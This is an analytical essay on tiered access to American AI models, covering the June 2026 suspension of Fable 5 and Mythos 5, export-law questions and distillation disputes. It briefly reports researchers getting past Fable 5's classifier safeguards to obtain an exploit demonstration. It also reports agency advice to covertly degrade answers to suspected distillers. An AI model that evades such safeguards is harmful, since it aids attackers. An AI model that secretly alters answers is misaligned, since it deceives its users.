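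### The degraded GPS signal

The US Defense Department used to add a deliberate error to the free civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. The error limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres, but American and allied forces could remove it.

Civilians also worked around the error that the US government deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A receiver at a known position can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships while another part of the government was adding the error. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and civilian accuracy immediately improved to about 20 metres.

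European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, after the signal had improved, which suggests that the poor signal wasn't their main reason for wanting it. They wanted a system under civilian control that the US government couldn't switch off or degrade during a war, and they wanted the industrial contracts.

China began its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994 and launched the first satellites in 2000. A retired Chinese colonel has claimed that the army lost track of its missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis because the United States interfered with GPS. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and the programme was already two years old. But even without such an incident, a rival planning for a war with the United States could see the danger of relying on an American signal.

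Europe and China both seem to have cared more about control than about the missing accuracy. But the free American signal made Galileo harder to finance. A group of companies was supposed to fund part of the system but gave up in 2007, partly because it was hard to see how to make money competing with GPS. European taxpayers paid instead, and Galileo's first services began in 2016.

### One model, two versions

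On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they detect one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the customer gets a notice. Mythos 5 doesn't have the hacking safeguards. Anthropic says that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never involve Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5.

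Fable 5 is therefore a cut-down variant that uses an older model to fill its gaps. Soviet engineers did something similar when they fitted the MiG-23MS with an older fighter's weapons system. But a MiG-23MS pilot had the old equipment on every flight, while most Fable 5 customers rarely encounter the older model. Biologists are an exception, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

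The arrangement also differs from the slow printers that economists use as an example of damaged goods. Anthropic charged the same for both versions, so it didn't weaken Fable 5 in order to separate customers by how much they would pay. It also sold Fable 5 to Americans, so a foreign bank that bought it got the same model as an American bank. By contrast, foreign air forces had rejected the F-20 mainly because the US Air Force didn't fly it.

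### Eighteen days in June

Three days after the release, Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government knew about it. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A law firm's account on Mondaq reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

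Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg later defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Helberg designed Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

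The finding seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account isn't neutral. If it is right, though, Washington had withdrawn a model from its allies over something a Chinese model could also do.

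A second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it.

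| From | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone Anthropic served | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anyone Anthropic served | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, so customers got back a slightly more restricted version of Fable 5.

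The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. For those 18 days, the best model Anthropic sold was Opus 4.8, so the order became an unplanned test of offering foreigners the previous model. But the test was too short to change anyone's research plans, and customers could use other companies' models in the meantime.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

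The second provision fits the order badly, because the order also covered Canadians, Germans and every other foreign national. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

A more basic difficulty is whether using an American model from abroad involves an export at all. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, but the company has to release the technology itself. A Fable 5 customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that using software remotely wasn't an export if the customer received no technology or source code.

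The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers may amount to selling the model, because a competitor can train its own model on them. But Harvard Law Review points out that ordinary software has a similar problem. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The possibility of such laborious copying was apparently not enough to make those releases exports.

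Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made it less likely that a court would settle the question. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

The department has since gone further with chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department's November rule on renting chips abroad departs from the bureau's earlier advice that computing services weren't exports. The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the general list of controlled goods.

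Handing over weights is probably an export under existing law, but it is unclear whether providing API access is too. A foreign government offered an API therefore can't look up under what circumstances Washington might end it. That uncertainty adds to the risk of being cut off, which already made a rival more likely to keep building in the threshold model.

### Who gets which model now?

OpenAI accepted similar limits without a formal order. On 26 June it restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The company said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" and that it expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

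In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. Both accounts could be true, since an official can influence a list of early customers without approving the release. In August, Senator Gillibrand's office complained in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the department and Anthropic had negotiated their settlement out of public view.

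The restrictions on general models didn't last. Anthropic now sells a successor, Fable 5.2, to individuals and businesses for 20 percent less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Under an executive order from 2 June, testing by the National Security Agency before a release was still voluntary as of late November.

Access to the strongest hacking abilities still depends on trust, and allies have been getting more access. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that Project Glasswing at first included only American participants, which frustrated foreign diplomats. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits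 on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

### Is this "export-grade" AI?

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that these events point towards a system in which each country gets a different version of the same American AI. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom would bargain for better models and shorter delays. Less trusted countries would get weaker models, closer monitoring and less notice before a withdrawal.

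The essay compares this with American arms exports but points out that a supplier can keep changing a hosted model after the sale. Even a country that negotiated a good version would have to keep negotiating to keep it good.

Washington also benefits from selling widely, because foreign customers help pay for the next American model and come to depend on American suppliers. The essay therefore expects broad access to everything below the frontier, with controls at the top. It recommends that Washington tell allies in advance what determines their level of access, when it might restrict that access and how they are protected against a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on.

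So far, the label "export-grade" fits only part of what has happened. In June, neither foreign nor American customers could get Fable 5, even in a weaker version. Since July, both have been able to buy the same general model. The companies decide who can use the unrestricted versions mainly by the work customers do, so an American novelist can't use Mythos 5 either. But nationality clearly matters for these versions too, since American organisations got access first in both April and June.

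The essay's prediction could still come true. Anthropic could easily give one country's customers stricter classifiers by changing settings, whereas Moscow needed a different production line to give foreigners a weaker tank turret.

### Would a foreign user know about a downgrade?

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advice on distillation. They accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies also asked developers to subtly alter their models' answers to distillation requests without telling the user.

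The agencies' advice is not binding, and it applies only to requests that a developer is highly confident are part of malicious distillation, rather than to Chinese users in general. The agencies have a clear reason to want secrecy, since a company that is refused can open another account, while one that gets slightly wrong answers may train its next model on them.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also pointed out that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

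The advice creates a problem for anyone who wants to offer a rival an older model through an API, because heavy honest use can look like distillation. A Chinese ministry that got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the supplier had altered the answer. Anthropic avoids this by telling Fable 5 customers when Opus 4.8 takes over, though this works only for customers who believe it always tells them.

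If a developer secretly altered the answers its model gave a paying government and somebody found out, customers elsewhere might start to wonder whether their answers had been altered too, much as arms buyers came to doubt Moscow.

### Statements, launches and budgets

The June order drew many angry statements. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry wrote that it had undermined Washington's strategy of getting other countries to adopt American AI. He also reports that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Spending is better evidence of commitment than speeches, but he was writing less than three weeks after the order, so governments can't have started many of those projects in response to it.

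Kerry sees a parallel with 2013, when he ran the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American internet surveillance. After the leaks, foreign customers looked for European data centres, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called for a European internet. The European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. But Europeans changed their laws much more than they changed their suppliers, and 13 years after the leaks, Chicago Policy Review still describes Europe's reliance on American technology as a strategic dependence.

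Some of the responses in June involved actual products. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, list three:

- Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that no border could block.
- The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen a day later.
- Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its new model.

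They say none of this was a coincidence, but large models take time to train, so the work on all three must have started before the order or depended on models that already existed. The order may have affected when these developers released their models and almost certainly affected how they advertised them. They advertised independence from Washington, which still shows that they thought customers wanted it.

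Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen. Both predate the June 2026 order, so they cannot be reactions to it. Researchers in the Emirates released K2-Think in September 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme announced its Qwen-based model that November, after building earlier models on open-weight ones from Meta and Google. They show that two of Washington's partners were already willing to use a rival's model when they could keep a copy and adapt it, in Singapore's case to the languages of South-East Asia.

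The same caution applies to usage figures. Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Customers' choices did change, but the shift was well under way before June, and low prices could explain much of it.

It is hard to find clear cases of a government raising a budget or cancelling an American contract because of the order. Budgets change slowly, so some effects may not have appeared yet. The order also lasted only 18 days, which gave finance ministries little reason to act quickly. The best-documented harm was to Legion, whose Canadian staff lost a tool they used for work.

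Washington's November rule requires more licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule was a response to the risk that chips would end up elsewhere, not to anyone's use of Qwen. But a country that can't be sure of getting chips to train its own model has more reason to build on someone else's.

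Countries that rely on Chinese models could also be cut off, because Beijing has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. If it did, Singapore and the Emirates would keep the versions of Qwen they have already downloaded, but those would fall further behind each month. They could go back to an American supplier, pay to train their own models or hope that someone else published a good one.

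### Older models given away

A few American developers have published the weights of older or smaller models for anyone to download, including rivals. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of 2024. By then Grok 2.5 was about a year old and two generations behind Grok 4, which xAI was already selling.

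The free release of Grok 2.5 offered little to a Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek had published R1 seven months earlier, and Alibaba's newest Qwen models were also free. Grok 2.5 predated the spread of reasoning models, and its licence prohibited using it to train other general-purpose models. Even a Chinese developer willing to ignore the licence had better models available for that purpose. China was only months behind the American frontier, so a model that old was unlikely to affect anyone's plans.

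OpenAI made a more serious offer the same month. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b under a licence that allowed almost any use. In OpenAI's own tests, the model reasoned about as well as o4-mini, a small model the company was still selling. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so anyone who downloaded gpt-oss-120b that week got something close to the previous generation of OpenAI's smaller models.

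No major Chinese developer visibly slowed down afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all released stronger models since. A lab might still have dropped a planned small model because gpt-oss-120b was good enough, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

These releases make it possible to distinguish the effect of a model's weakness from the effect of fearing its loss, which the June order didn't. Nobody can switch off weights that a Chinese company has already downloaded, but Chinese developers kept building their own models. Protection from a cut-off therefore wasn't enough to make them stop, at least when the free model was no better than what they could soon build. xAI and OpenAI also hadn't promised a steady supply of newer models, so a Chinese laboratory that gave up training in August 2025 couldn't have counted on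 getting a successor.
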